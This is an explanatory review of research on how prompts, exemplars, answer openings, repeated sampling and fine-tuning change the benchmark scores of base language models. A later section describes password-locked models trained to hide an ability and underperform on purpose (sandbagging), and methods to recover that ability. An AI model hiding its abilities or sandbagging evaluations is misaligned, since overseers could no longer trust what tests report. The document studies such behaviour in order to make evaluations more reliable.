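Testers usually give base models exemplars, often the same ones for every family. This practice depends on the second and fifth premises listed earlier, that exemplars don't hold a model back and that this is true in every family. Experiments since 2025 contradict both. In one, the same four exemplars raised one model's score by 18 points and lowered another's by 10.

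### Base models that do better with the bare question

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, tested two base models from Qwen2.5-Math, a family that Alibaba trained further on mathematical text. They prompted the models with four exemplars, with the question alone, or with one of two templates, which are fixed text wrapped around the question. The "R1 template" describes a conversation in which an assistant thinks before answering. The "Qwen template" uses a chat layout and asks for step-by-step reasoning with a boxed answer. The models used greedy decoding and could write up to 3,000 tokens.

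| Prompt | 1.5B, five benchmarks | 7B, five benchmarks | 1.5B, MATH-500 | 7B, MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four exemplars | 19.7% | 23.8% | 50.4% | 61.6% |
| R1 template | 7.9% | 0.0% | 21.2% | 0.0% |
| Qwen template | 24.2% | 26.5% | 33.0% | 50.6% |
| Question only | 33.1% | 38.2% | 61.8% | 69.0% |

Prompting with the bare question scored 13 to 14 points higher on average than prompting with four exemplars, a relative gain of more than 60%. The scores on one of the five benchmarks, a set of questions from the AMC competition, may not be comparable. The AMC scores with exemplars, 20.0% and 22.5%, are possible on a test of 40 questions but not on one of 83, while all the other AMC scores fit a test of 83. Without AMC, the lead is still 11 to 12 points.

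Exemplars lowered accuracy most on hard problems. The two models together solved 1 of 60 AIME problems with exemplars and 11 of 60 when given only the question. (The 7B model's printed AIME score of 0.2 must mean 20%, or the average would be wrong.) Exemplars also did worse than the Qwen template on AIME, although they clearly beat it on MATH-500.

Liu and colleagues suggest that the training data explain this. Qwen2.5-Math's pretraining included question-and-answer pairs from chat data, and they suspect that its developers joined each question directly to its answer. A bare question would then look like the start of a training document, and adding any text around it would make the prompt less familiar to the model.

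Six base models received 500 problems from the MATH training set in a test of how they respond to bare questions. GPT-4o-mini judged whether each response tried to answer the question or just continued the text. The Qwen2.5 models always answered. Llama 3.1 8B and the DeepSeek models answered more often with a suitable template, and DeepSeek-V3-Base answered least often without one.

The Qwen models had learned to answer bare questions, but the evidence doesn't establish how. Liu and colleagues present their explanation as a hypothesis, and a model that had memorised test questions and their solutions could behave the same way. The hypothesis also explains the effect of the templates better than it explains the effect of the exemplars. Four solved problems followed by a fifth question also look a lot like question-and-answer text, so something else must explain why they lowered the scores.

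Hu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL*, found a similar effect of templates in a larger, general-purpose model. The Qwen2.5 32B base model scored 70.1% on MATH-500 with the bare question, but 46.8% and 41.7% with two chat templates. Both templates asked for a boxed answer, which should have made scoring easier. On GPQA Diamond, the set of difficult science questions, the model's scores with the three prompts were within 3 points of each other. The experiment didn't include exemplars, so it supports only the finding about templates.

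### The first two tokens of an answer

The first words of a base model's response can determine what kind of answer it writes. Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* by supplying the first two tokens of each response and letting the model continue. They used no exemplars in the main experiments and did not change the model's weights.

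The Allen Institute for AI publishes the training data for its model Olmo-3-7B. For this model, the first token was a full stop followed by a blank line, which completed the last sentence of the prompt, and the second was "Okay". This opening raised the base model's score on MATH-500 from 42% to 78%, compared with 75% for a version that the institute had trained by reinforcement learning. For the base version of Qwen3-14B, "Alright" and a comma raised the score from 72% to 87%, the same as after reinforcement learning.

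In one problem, the 834 students who take music make up two-thirds of a school. When the response began with "Answer", Olmo wrote 1002 and stopped. When the response began with "Okay", Olmo used 335 tokens and found the correct total, 1251.

On AIME 2024, the opening raised Olmo's score from 12% to 23%, while the version trained by reinforcement learning reached 35%. On GSM8K, the opening raised the score from 45% to 86%, compared with 61% for the reinforcement learning version. On a programming test, though, "Alright" lowered Qwen3-14B's score from 86% to 83%.

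Longer answers explain only part of the gain. Olmo's average response grew from 4,800 to 6,700 tokens, but responses with some other openings were about twice that long and still scored below the usual 42%. When Wang and colleagues cut off responses at the same length and scored what remained, the "Okay" responses were ahead at every limit from 1,000 tokens up.

### Finding an opening without an answer key

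The search for openings used 30 problems from the MATH training set and no reference answers. It had four steps:

1. List the 20 openings of up to two tokens that the model itself considers most probable, on average, after these problems.
2. Sample 16 responses to each problem with each opening.
3. Discard any opening that increases the share of responses without a final answer by more than 10 percentage points.
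4. Choose the opening with the most agreement among its answers.

Wang and colleagues measured agreement by entropy. If a share pₐ of the 16 responses to a problem gives answer a, the entropy in bits is

H = −Σₐ pₐ log₂ pₐ

This is 0 when all 16 answers are the same, 1 when they are split evenly between two answers, and 4 when they are all different. Its average over the 30 problems was 0.44 with Olmo's chosen opening and 1.46 with no fixed opening.

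The method works to the extent that correct answers agree and wrong ones differ. When the team tried 500 openings on MATH-500, the method chose the one that ranked eighth, only 1.1 points below the best. But a model can be consistently wrong. An opening with the word "Problem" had the fifth-lowest entropy of Olmo's 20 candidates but scored 6.3%, because the model tended to restate the task without solving it. For Llama 3.1 8B, the candidate with the most agreement was the end-of-text marker.

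### How "chicken" became a signal to reason

"Okay" probably works because of Olmo's training data. During mid-training, a late stage of pretraining with more carefully chosen text, the model was trained on many long machine-written solutions, 83% of which began with "Okay". Wang and colleagues repeated part of mid-training with edited text to test whether this association causes the effect.

The experiment used three versions of a 10-billion-token training set. The first was the original, and in the second, "chicken" replaced "okay" everywhere. The third kept that change and also replaced the label "Question:" with "Okay," in a collection of short questions and answers. All three runs started from the same weights and used the same settings and document order. The table shows MATH-500 scores with each word placed after a full stop and a blank line.

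| First word of the response | Original text | "Okay" becomes "chicken" | "Question:" also becomes "Okay," |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's own choice | 13.8% | 23.3% | 26.7% |
| Okay | 31.9% | 38.3% | 0.2% |
| Chicken | 2.4% | 37.2% | 40.1% |
| Hmm | 30.4% | 37.5% | 40.2% |

With the original text, a response that began with "Chicken" often turned into an invented problem about chicken nuggets. After the first edit, starting with "Chicken" worked almost as well as starting with "Okay". The model still used "chicken" to mean the bird in ordinary sentences.

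"Okay" still worked after the first edit, probably because it already helped before mid-training began. But its probability after the blank line and full stop fell from 15% to about 0.00005%, so the model almost never produced it. The second edit gave "Okay" a new association with short questions, and the model then wrote a new question and answer of that kind instead of solving the problem.

Each version was trained only once at this size, but chance is very unlikely to explain the results. An edit of the full 100-billion-token set raised the score with "Chicken" from 18% to 77%, and the edits had similar effects on a second model, SmolLM3-3B. Word frequency alone doesn't explain the association, since "Hmm" opened only 13 of about 149,000 machine-written solutions yet worked nearly as well as "Okay".

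Instructions in the prompt can get their effect in the same way. The team replaced "step by step" with "duck duck goose" throughout the 10-billion-token set and retrained the model. With the prompt "Think duck duck goose", the model's score on MATH-500 rose from 6% before the edit to 17% after it. The retrained model scored 15% with "Think step by step". So a base model's response to a prompt can depend on what followed similar words in training as well as on what the words mean.

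### Four exemplars and seven base models

Wang and colleagues also tested base models with a standard set of four MATH exemplars, which have short solutions. The next table compares this prompt with two prompts without exemplars, one with an instruction to begin the last line with "Answer:" and the other with an instruction to box the answer. The last two columns give the best score for each kind of prompt when the researchers also fixed the opening. A dash means the comparison doesn't include that prompt.

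| Base model | None, "Answer:" line | None, boxed answer | Four exemplars | Four exemplars, fixed opening | None, fixed opening |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 63.3% | – | 53.3% | 41.0% | 66.1% |
| Qwen3-14B | 55.3% | 72.2% | 52.3% | 83.0% | 86.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | 43.6% | 54.9% | 47.3% | 63.8% | 71.5% |
| Olmo-3-32B | 69.8% | 46.0% | 44.4% | 87.0% | 91.5% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 42.2% | 35.2% | 38.8% | 67.5% | 77.9% |
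| SmolLM3-3B | 19.3% | 20.9% | 38.0% | 38.2% | 50.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.5% | – | 18.7% | 16.8% | 2.0% |

Exemplars lowered Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by 10 points, fairly close to the 7-point drop that Liu and colleagues measured on the same benchmark with a different prompt. Exemplars raised SmolLM3's score by at least 17 points and Llama's by 18. For the other models, the effect depended on which prompt without exemplars was used for comparison. Qwen3-14B, for example, scored 20 points lower with exemplars than with the boxed prompt, but only 3 points lower than with the "Answer:" prompt.

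Llama's gain may come mostly from formatting. Without exemplars, the scoring program could not find an answer in 94% of its responses. The exemplars fixed much of this problem, but the scores don't show whether they also improved the reasoning.

Comparing the two columns with exemplars is more informative about underestimation, because both use the same exemplars and question. Fixing two tokens raised Olmo-3-7B's score by 29 points, Qwen3-14B's by 31 and Olmo-3-32B's by 43. The standard four-exemplar score therefore underestimated these models by at least that much, since they could solve the additional problems with the exemplars still in the prompt.

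The underestimation also changes the models' ranking. With four exemplars, Qwen2.5-Math-7B ranks first of the seven and Olmo-3-32B fourth. With each model's best tested prompt, Olmo-3-32B ranks first with 91.5% and Qwen2.5-Math-7B fifth with 66.1%. The comparison is slightly unfair to Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which has a short context window and had to answer within 3,072 tokens, a tenth of what the others got. But this limit probably lowered its score only a little, since only 6% of its responses reached it under the "Answer:" prompt.

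For Llama, none of the tested openings did better than the four exemplars, so they give no evidence that the exemplars underestimate the model, though another prompt could. Wang and colleagues suggest that openings work less well on models trained on less text that pairs such words with reasoning.

### Longer exemplars and harder problems

Short exemplars may lead a base model to write short solutions. With the "Answer:" prompt, Qwen2.5-Math-7B's responses averaged 812 tokens without exemplars and 444 with them. If its accuracy fell because its responses were shorter, exemplars with longer reasoning should lower accuracy less.

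In *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base*, Yandex varied the length of the reasoning in its MATH-500 exemplars. Longer reasoning generally raised scores, although the effect varied by model. Yandex then chose exemplars that worked well for several models. That choice may explain why DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored much higher in Yandex's test than in DeepSeek's own four-exemplar test on MATH, though the two tests differ in other ways.

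The result seems to conflict with Cheng and colleagues' finding that long DeepSeek-R1 solutions, used as exemplars, gave instruction-tuned models no consistent advantage over prompts without exemplars. The kind of model could explain the difference, because an instruction-tuned model has already learned how to lay out a solution, while a base model may take both the layout and the length from its prompt.

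Even exemplars of 500 tokens each could lead a model to stop too soon on a competition problem that needs 10,000 tokens of reasoning, so Yandex leaves exemplars out of its hardest tests. Without exemplars, its own base model and Qwen3.5-35B each solved 96.7% of the AIME 2026 problems at least once in 32 tries, and Nemotron 3 Super solved 90.0%.

LiveCodeBench, a test of algorithmic programming problems, is the only benchmark Yandex ran both ways. The table gives pass@1 on LiveCodeBench and the MATH-500 scores.

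| Base model | Total parameters | MATH-500, five exemplars | LiveCodeBench, one exemplar | LiveCodeBench, no exemplars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B | 35 billion | 81.9% | 50.4% | 51.9% |
| AliceAI-Foundation | 80 billion | 91.1% | 50.5% | 60.4% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 120 billion | 84.8% | 50.4% | 34.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 284 billion | 80.7% | 38.1% | near zero |

The first three models are practically tied with one exemplar but up to 26 points apart without it. Without the exemplar, Yandex's model scored 10 points higher and Nemotron scored 16 points lower. Yandex also switched from greedy decoding to sampling at a temperature of 1 when it removed the exemplar, which could explain some of these changes. But it used the same new sampling for every model, so the models must differ in how they respond to the exemplar, the sampling or both.

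DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored near zero in every setting Yandex tried. A lack of mathematical ability can't be the reason, since the model solved four-fifths of MATH-500 with five exemplars. More likely, it often didn't produce a solution when given only a question. That would fit what Liu and colleagues observed in the older DeepSeek-V3-Base, but the two models have different training data. GLM-4.5-Air, another large base model, also did much worse without exemplars.

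Yandex's model probably did well without exemplars because its pretraining ended with 280 billion tokens chosen to develop reasoning and tool use. A model trained this way is closer to a reasoning model than the base models of 2022 were, although developers call both "base" models.

### Base and instruction-tuned versions of the same model

If training data determine how a model responds to exemplars, instruction tuning should change that response. *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?* (Munjal, Christophe and colleagues, 2026) used pass@20 to compare the base and instruction-tuned versions of several models with 0.6 billion to a trillion parameters.

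On GSM8K, eight exemplars helped the instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3 70B and the trillion-parameter Kimi K2 much more than the base versions. The tuned Llama rose from about 58% without exemplars to 91.5%, and the tuned Kimi K2 rose from about 68% to 95.8%. The base Llama rose only from 90.8% to 95.4%, and the base Kimi K2 fell from 98.9% to 97.9%. With exemplars, the difference between the base and tuned versions of each model nearly disappeared.

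Munjal and colleagues infer that instruction-tuned models rely more on exemplars. But the low scores without exemplars are hard to accept as a measure of reasoning, and seem more likely to come from an answer format that the scoring program couldn't read. If they did measure reasoning, a tuned Kimi K2 that solves 96% of these grade-school word problems with exemplars would fail a third of them in all 20 tries without exemplars. The team also found large scoring effects on MATH-500, where Qwen3-14B's base version led the tuned one by 10.8 points under one scoring program and by 0.8 under another.

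The base models also had an advantage in how they produced their 20 answers. They started from the 20 most probable first tokens and continued each by greedy decoding, while the tuned models used ordinary sampling. The opening matters a lot to a base model, and 20 different openings are likely to include at least one that leads to proper reasoning. This may have made exemplars look less useful to base models than they would if each model gave only one answer.

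Wang and colleagues found that the opening made little difference after full post-training. It changed the MATH-500 scores of Olmo's instruction-tuned and reasoning versions by less than 2 points. Qwen3-14B gained 6 points with thinking mode off and nothing with it on. Reinforcement learning alone did not remove the opening's effect. An Olmo-3-32B model that the team trained this way scored 89.7% with its training prompt but only 54.3% when asked for a boxed answer. Adding the "Okay" opening to the second prompt raised the score to 92.4%.

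The base-model scores in the study by Munjal and colleagues also allow a comparison between model families. They cover GSM8K and MedCalc, a set of more than 1,000 clinical calculations. Two 3-billion-parameter models from different developers have identical scores in six of MedCalc's seven categories, which looks like a copying error, so the table covers only the other six.

| Base model | GSM8K, none | GSM8K, exemplars | MedCalc, none | MedCalc, exemplars |
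|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 86.5% | 83.3% | 42.7% | 52.1% |
| Qwen3 8B | 97.7% | 93.0% | 52.1% | 72.4% |
| Qwen3 14B | 97.7% | 96.2% | 70.1% | 79.1% |
| Llama 3 70B | 90.8% | 95.4% | 51.7% | 61.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 96.6% | 97.1% | 63.0% | 79.0% |
| Kimi K2 | 98.9% | 97.9% | 76.2% | 89.4% |

On GSM8K, exemplars lowered the scores of all three Qwen3 models and raised Llama's. On MedCalc, they raised the same Qwen3 models' scores by 9 to 20 points. Exemplars therefore seem to hurt these models on familiar school problems but help them on an unfamiliar kind of calculation. Some of the MedCalc gain may not count as elicitation, though, because an exemplar may show a clinical formula that the test question needs and the model didn't know.

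### Why the same exemplars help one family and hurt another

A base model can respond to a problem in several ways, and its score is an average over them. If a share wᵢ of its responses is of type i, and a fraction Aᵢ of those are correct, then

score = Σᵢ wᵢ Aᵢ

Olmo-3-7B's ordinary responses on MATH-500 are a good example. Wang and colleagues sorted 2,000 of them by how they began:

| Beginning of the response | Share of responses | Correct |
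|---|---|---|
| Full stop and a blank line | 29% | 71.6% |
| Full stop and a single line break | 56% | 24.8% |
| Anything else | 15% | 45.6% |

The average is 0.29 × 71.6 + 0.56 × 24.8 + 0.15 × 45.6, or 41.5%. If every response were of the first type and accuracy for that type stayed the same, the score would be 71.6%. When the team supplied the full stop and blank line every time, the model scored 76.6%.

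Exemplars can change the shares too, and whether this helps depends on what the model would have done without them. Suppose that two models are equally accurate in each way of responding. They get 80% of problems right when they reason at length, 50% when they write a short solution, and none when they produce no usable answer. (All these numbers are invented.)

Without exemplars, the first model reasons at length 60% of the time, writes a short solution 30% of the time and fails to answer 10% of the time, so it scores 63%. The second reasons at length only 2% of the time, writes a short solution 8% of the time and fails to answer 90% of the time, so it scores about 6%. When a tester adds exemplars with short solutions, both models write short solutions 90% of the time, reason at length 5% of the time and fail to answer 5% of the time, so both score 49%. The exemplars lower the first model's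 score by 14 points and raise the second's by 43, but both models still score 31 points below the 80% they can reach when they reason at length.

Qwen2.5-Math-7B resembles the first model, since it answered well without exemplars and wrote shorter answers with them. DeepSeek-V4-Flash resembles the second. Llama 3.1 8B also needed exemplars to give usable answers, but nobody has yet found an opening that makes it reason much better.

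Experiments directly support some parts of this explanation. Prescribing only the opening changed the accuracy of Olmo and Qwen3 models, so the opening caused the change. Wang and colleagues also swapped openings between Olmo-3-7B and its version trained by reinforcement learning. The base model scored 77.7% when it continued the trained model's openings, and the trained model scored 43.7% when it continued the base model's. The "chicken" experiment showed that training data can give an opening this effect.

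Other parts are inferences. The retraining experiments changed the effect of openings and of one instruction, but no study here trained two otherwise identical models on different text and then gave both the same exemplars. The claim that question-and-answer text made Qwen2.5 do better without exemplars therefore rests on comparisons between model families, which also differ in architecture, size and nearly everything else about their training. Even within one model, prompts with and without exemplars often differ in their instructions and answer formats too.

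Olmo would suit the missing experiment because its training data are public. Researchers could run mid-training with and without question-and-answer documents, keep the rest of the text the same, and test both models with zero, four and eight exemplars. If the hypothesis about Qwen is correct, exemplars should help the model trained on question-and-answer documents less than the other model, or even hurt it. Varying the length of the solutions in the exemplars would show whether any loss comes from shorter reasoning.

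## What better prompts, repeated sampling and fine-tuning add

Most of the comparisons so far changed the exemplars or removed them. A tester can also search for a better prompt, collect many answers to each question, or fine-tune the model (train it further on examples of the task). These methods often raise the score, but the higher score doesn't always measure the same ability as the original one.

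### Searching for a better prompt

Aali, Mohsin and colleagues (2025), in *Structured Prompts Improve Evaluation of Language Models*, tested six models on GSM8K, two sets of difficult academic questions and four medical benchmarks. Their standard prompt comes from the HELM benchmark suite and asks for an answer without exemplars or written reasoning. They compared it with four prompts built with DSPy, a software framework for writing and optimising prompts:

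- A plain prompt puts HELM's instruction in DSPy's layout.
- Zero-shot chain of thought adds a request for reasoning.
- A random search collects questions that the model has answered correctly and tries 16 sets of them as exemplars.
- A guided search tries 13 combinations of exemplars and rewritten instructions, using earlier results to choose what to try next.

Both searches could use at most three exemplars. They chose the winning prompt on questions outside the test set.

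Across all models and benchmarks, the average score was 60.5% with the standard prompt and 61.4% with the plain DSPy prompt. It rose to 66.2% with zero-shot chain of thought and was barely higher, at 66.3%, with the two searches. The table gives each model's average over the seven benchmarks.

| Model | Standard prompt | Zero-shot chain of thought | Random search for exemplars | Best of the five prompts |
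|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 64.8% | 69.4% | 69.3% | 69.8% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 61.4% | 66.2% | 66.2% | 66.2% |
| GPT-4o | 61.0% | 65.7% | 65.9% | 65.9% |
| o3-mini | 70.9% | 72.7% | 73.1% | 73.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 57.2% | 64.0% | 64.2% | 64.2% |
| Qwen3 4B | 47.8% | 59.0% | 60.3% | 60.4% |

The standard prompt's gap ranges from 2.3 points for o3-mini to 12.6 for Qwen3 4B. The small gap for o3-mini makes sense because it is a reasoning model and doesn't need to be told to reason. Its best score came from the plain DSPy prompt. Many newer models also reason by default, so asking them to reason would probably help them less than it helped the other five models.

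### The cost of leaving out the reasoning

The prompt that did badly had no exemplars and no chain of thought. The random search produced few-shot chain-of-thought prompts, and their average score was within 0.5 points of the best prompt's for every model. These results are therefore not evidence against few-shot chain-of-thought prompting.

In a further experiment on MedCalc, the set of clinical calculations, Aali and colleagues compared prompts that had the same instructions and exemplars, with and without a request for reasoning. Optimised exemplars did not make up for missing reasoning. Qwen3 4B averaged 8.7% without reasoning and 21.7% with it, while GPT-4o averaged 19.9% and 26.8%.

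The study does not rule out that few-shot prompts underestimate a model. Its searches fitted the exemplars to each model and benchmark, whereas most developers use one fixed set for every model. The searches also tried at most three exemplars, fewer than the eight usually used for GSM8K.

Each answer had to be shorter than 200 tokens, which may have hidden some of the benefit of better prompts. Claude 3.7 Sonnet never scored above 84.0% on GSM8K, possibly because the limit cut off some of its solutions. Cheng and colleagues measured about 86% for the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B.

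A search can also pick a bad prompt. On MMLU-Pro, a set of academic questions, Llama 3.3 70B scored 68.5% with zero-shot chain of thought but 56.5% after the guided search. For this benchmark, the search compared prompts on only 35 questions. A score on so few questions has a standard error of about 8 points, so the search can easily pick a worse prompt.

### Which ranking changes are real?

When each model used its best prompt, the ranking changed on five of the seven benchmarks. Picking the best prompt after the test slightly favours lucky scores. But some of the reversals also appear when every model gets the same zero-shot chain-of-thought prompt.

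On GSM8K, GPT-4o trailed Gemini 2.0 Flash by 2.9 points with the standard prompt but led it by 7.6 points with zero-shot chain of thought. Each score comes from 1,000 questions, so chance is very unlikely to explain the 7.6-point lead. On MedCalc, o3-mini led Claude 3.7 Sonnet by 13 points with the standard prompt, then trailed it by 1.1 points. Chance could explain the 1.1-point gap, but it almost certainly doesn't explain the loss of the 13-point lead.

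Qwen3 4B ranked last on all seven benchmarks with the standard prompt. With the best prompts, it beat Llama 3.3 70B, a model about 18 times its size, by 0.1 to 1.1 points on three of them. Those leads are so small that the two models are better described as tied on all three. One of the three is MMLU-Pro, where Llama had led by almost 20 points with the standard prompt.

### Majority voting

A tester can also ask the same question many times with the same prompt. In majority voting, the program samples several chains of thought, extracts their final answers, and submits the most common one. Xuezhi Wang and others from the team behind chain-of-thought prompting introduced this method in 2022 as "self-consistency". It raised scores without changing the exemplars or the model's weights, so even then a single greedy answer understated what those models could do.

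Voting can help because several lines of reasoning often lead to the correct answer. Suppose a model has a 30% chance of following one line of reasoning to the wrong answer, 18, and a 20% chance of following each of three others to the right answer, 23. Greedy decoding may follow the most likely line and answer 18. Voting counts samples by their final answer, so 23 gets about 60% of the votes and usually wins.

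Voting fails when the most common answer is wrong. For example, if a model gets one problem right 60% of the time and another 30% of the time, and all its wrong attempts at a problem give the same answer, voting over many samples will usually get the first problem right and the second wrong.

| | One answer | Majority of 5 | pass@5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem solved 60% of the time | 60% | 68% | 99% |
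| Problem solved 30% of the time | 30% | 16% | 83% |
| Average | 45% | 42% | 91% |

Voting raises accuracy on the easier problem and lowers it on the harder one. If the wrong answers to the harder problem were spread evenly over seven values, each would appear 10% of the time, and the correct answer would usually win a vote over many samples.

Pass@5 is far higher, but it is only an upper bound unless something other than the answer key, such as a program's unit tests, can identify the correct answer. A majority vote needs no answer key, so users can achieve its score in practice.

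### Base models with hundreds of tries

Testers usually estimate pass@k by drawing more samples than they need. If c of n samples are correct, the chance that a random set of k contains at least one correct sample is

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k samples from n. With 2 correct answers in 64 samples, pass@1 is 3% and pass@8 is 24%.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) used this measure in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* to find out what base models could do before reinforcement learning. They tested Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 models on mathematics, and other models on programming and visual problems. They gave the base models no exemplars, to avoid influencing their reasoning. The base models often wrote badly formatted or meaningless responses, but with enough samples they produced correct solutions to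 hard problems.

The versions trained by reinforcement learning did better than the base models with one try, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds of tries. On the Minerva benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model led its trained version by about 9 points at pass@128. In one training run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell.

Yue and colleagues conclude that this training mostly increased how often the model gave solutions it could already produce. On AIME 2024, the base model could also solve nearly every problem that the trained model solved. It also assigned high probability to the trained model's responses, as one would expect if it could have written them.

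On 821 competition problems, even the best reinforcement learning method tested had a pass@1 (the success rate with one try) more than 42 points below the base model's pass@256 (the share of problems solved at least once in 256 tries). Testing a model with one answer per problem can therefore miss many problems that it sometimes solves, with or without exemplars in the prompt.

Not all newer training methods fit this pattern. In *INFUSER* (2026), a model trained from Qwen3 8B stayed ahead of its base model up to pass@128 on four mathematics benchmarks, but on a general reasoning benchmark the base model caught up at pass@4. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) explains that ordinary training may struggle to add new abilities because a problem with no correct samples gives the model no successful solution to learn from. It argues that outside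 structure, such as a planned sequence of problems, can overcome this.

Pass@k depends on the number of tries, so neither result settles what the base model "can" do. A problem that a model solves once in 1,000 attempts has a pass@256 of 23% and a pass@1024 of 64%. Calling such a problem solvable is reasonable if someone can run a thousand attempts and check them, but it would mislead a person who needs one dependable answer.

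### Lucky guesses

The same numbers show a problem with pass@k, which is that random guessing can score highly. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that guessed at random would also be right once in 1,000 attempts on average, and its pass@1024 would be 64%. On a multiple-choice question with four options, random guessing gives a pass@8 of 90%. *INFUSER* excludes pure multiple-choice tests from its comparison for this reason. *Transformation-Augmented GRPO for Enhancing Exploration in Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2026) recommends 2 to 32 samples because very large numbers give flawed reasoning too many chances to reach the right answer.

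To check for lucky guesses, Yue and colleagues took the GSM8K questions that the base model had solved in fewer than 5% of its attempts and read every chain of thought that ended in the correct answer. Of 25 such questions, 24 had at least one valid solution. On AIME 2024, 5 of 6 did, leaving out one ambiguous case. Guessing therefore explains little of the GSM8K result, but the AIME sample is too small to support a firm conclusion.

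Reading solutions by hand is slow, so *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) uses another language model to judge the reasoning. Its stricter score counts a correct answer only if the chain of thought is also correct. *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?* (Taşaltı, Hüdaverdi and Semedo, 2026) found that this requirement lowered pass@64 by an average of 19.7 points for Qwen2.5 models but only 4.1 points for the newer Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4 models.

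The small drop for newer models doesn't prove that their reasoning is sound, because the judges were poor at finding mistakes. Taşaltı and colleagues changed one number in the middle of each of 720 correct solutions, and three judges still approved 92% to 98% of them, about as many as before the change. When the researchers changed only the final answer, approval fell to 18% for one judge, 34% for another and 71% for the third. Two of the judges mainly checked whether the reasoning and the answer agreed.

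Repeated sampling also can't make up for a token limit that cuts off most of the answers. With a limit of about 16,000 tokens per answer, Qwen3.5 models had a pass@64 of 91.7% on AIME 2026 with thinking mode off and 40.0% with it on. Thinking made the answers longer, and 87% of them reached the limit. With a limit of about 64,000 tokens, pass@64 with thinking rose to 96.7%.

### Repeated sampling with and without an exemplar

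A few-shot score for one answer and a zero-shot pass@64 differ in both the prompt and the number of tries. Isolating the effect of the prompt requires the same number of tries with and without exemplars. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* allows this comparison on LiveCodeBench, before and after the reasoning stage that ended the model's pretraining.

| Version of Yandex's model | pass@5, no exemplars | pass@5, one exemplar |
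|---|---|---|
| Before the reasoning stage | 37.1% | 63.1% |
| After the reasoning stage | 80.9% | 69.0% |

Before this stage, the model scored 26 points higher with an exemplar than without one, but afterwards it scored 12 points lower. Allowing five tries did not remove the effect of the prompt. Whether the prompt with the exemplar or the one without it underestimated the model depended on the model's training.

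These figures also come close to the missing experiment on training data and exemplars, since the models in both rows have the same architecture, size and earlier training. They support the view that training on long reasoning can turn a helpful exemplar into a harmful one. But the later version also trained for longer, so the two versions differ in the amount of training as well as its content.

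### Models that hide an ability behind a password

To know a model's true level in advance, Greenblatt and colleagues built models that hide an ability on purpose. Their method had four steps:

1. Train a capable model to do well on a task. For programming, they used a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model.
2. Train a copy to answer equally well when the prompt contains a password, and otherwise to imitate a much weaker model with 1 billion parameters.
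3. Try to recover the ability by fine-tuning the copy, without using the password.
4. Compare the result with the copy's score when it gets the password.

The score with the password is a known ceiling, so comparing other scores with it shows how much ability an elicitation method missed. The main tasks were programming, MATH, explaining errors in code, and MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge. On MMLU, the researchers also trained the model to answer badly when its prompt contained an exemplar with a correct answer, so a one-exemplar test would have badly underestimated its ability.

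Fine-tuning needed few examples. On tasks with long answers, training many times on a single good solution often recovered most of the hidden ability, whereas MMLU required a few hundred examples. Greenblatt and colleagues suggest this is because a full written answer is more informative than a multiple-choice letter and harder to memorise.

Training on one group of MATH problems also restored performance on the others, in some cases even when the researchers had locked each group with a different password. The training examples can't have taught the model all the recovered skills one by one, so this is strong evidence that fine-tuning mostly revealed abilities the model already had.

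### Where fine-tuning fell short

Fine-tuning did not always recover a model's full ability. When Greenblatt and colleagues fine-tuned models on solutions from the weaker Llama 7B, the models did better than Llama but often stayed far below their full ability, and more examples did not close the gap. On explaining coding errors, the model fell far short even when fine-tuned on good reference answers, probably because it couldn't imitate them well. This limitation matters most for models that are better at a task than the people writing their examples.

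When the team had no good examples, it used reinforcement learning to reward the model for correct answers. This recovered most of the ability in programming and error explanation, but only if the model already gave some good answers. On MATH, the locked model imitated such a weak solver that it rarely produced a correct solution to reinforce.

A password lock is also simpler than most reasons for a low score, because the model only has to learn to answer well if the password is present. The hidden skill was also recent, since the researchers had just trained the model to do the task well. To test a more deeply embedded lock, they trained very small models from scratch with the lock in place. Fine-tuning still unlocked these models, but it took two to four times as much data as for models locked after training.

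Tests in 2026 on newer and larger models had mixed results. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) uses eleven password-locked models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. It takes fine-tuning as the standard and finds that changing a model's internal activations (the numbers it computes while running) works about as well.

*Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) offers weaker support for fine-tuning. It compares several methods on two Mistral base models. One has a password lock, and the other's ability is hidden by circuit breaking, training that disrupts a model's internal activations.

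| Method | Password-locked | Circuit-broken |
|---|---|---|
| Five exemplars | 57.8% | 26.8% |
| Fixed opening for the answer | 57.0% | 60.8% |
| Fine-tuning a small set of added weights | 39.2% | 55.2% |
| Fine-tuning all weights | 28.2% | 58.4% |

Five exemplars scored 19 to 30 points higher than fine-tuning on the password-locked model, but 28 to 32 points lower on the circuit-broken one. A tester who used only fine-tuning as the reference would have concluded that the exemplars revealed everything the password-locked model could do, when in fact fine-tuning had fallen short.

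Fine-tuning scores for the password-locked model also varied widely, with standard deviations of 12 and 17 points over five runs. This suggests that the training procedure is unreliable rather than that the model has reached a fixed limit. Testers should therefore report several runs and treat a fine-tuned score as a lower bound on what elicitation can reach, rather than as the model's true ability.

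### Has fine-tuning revealed the ability or taught it?

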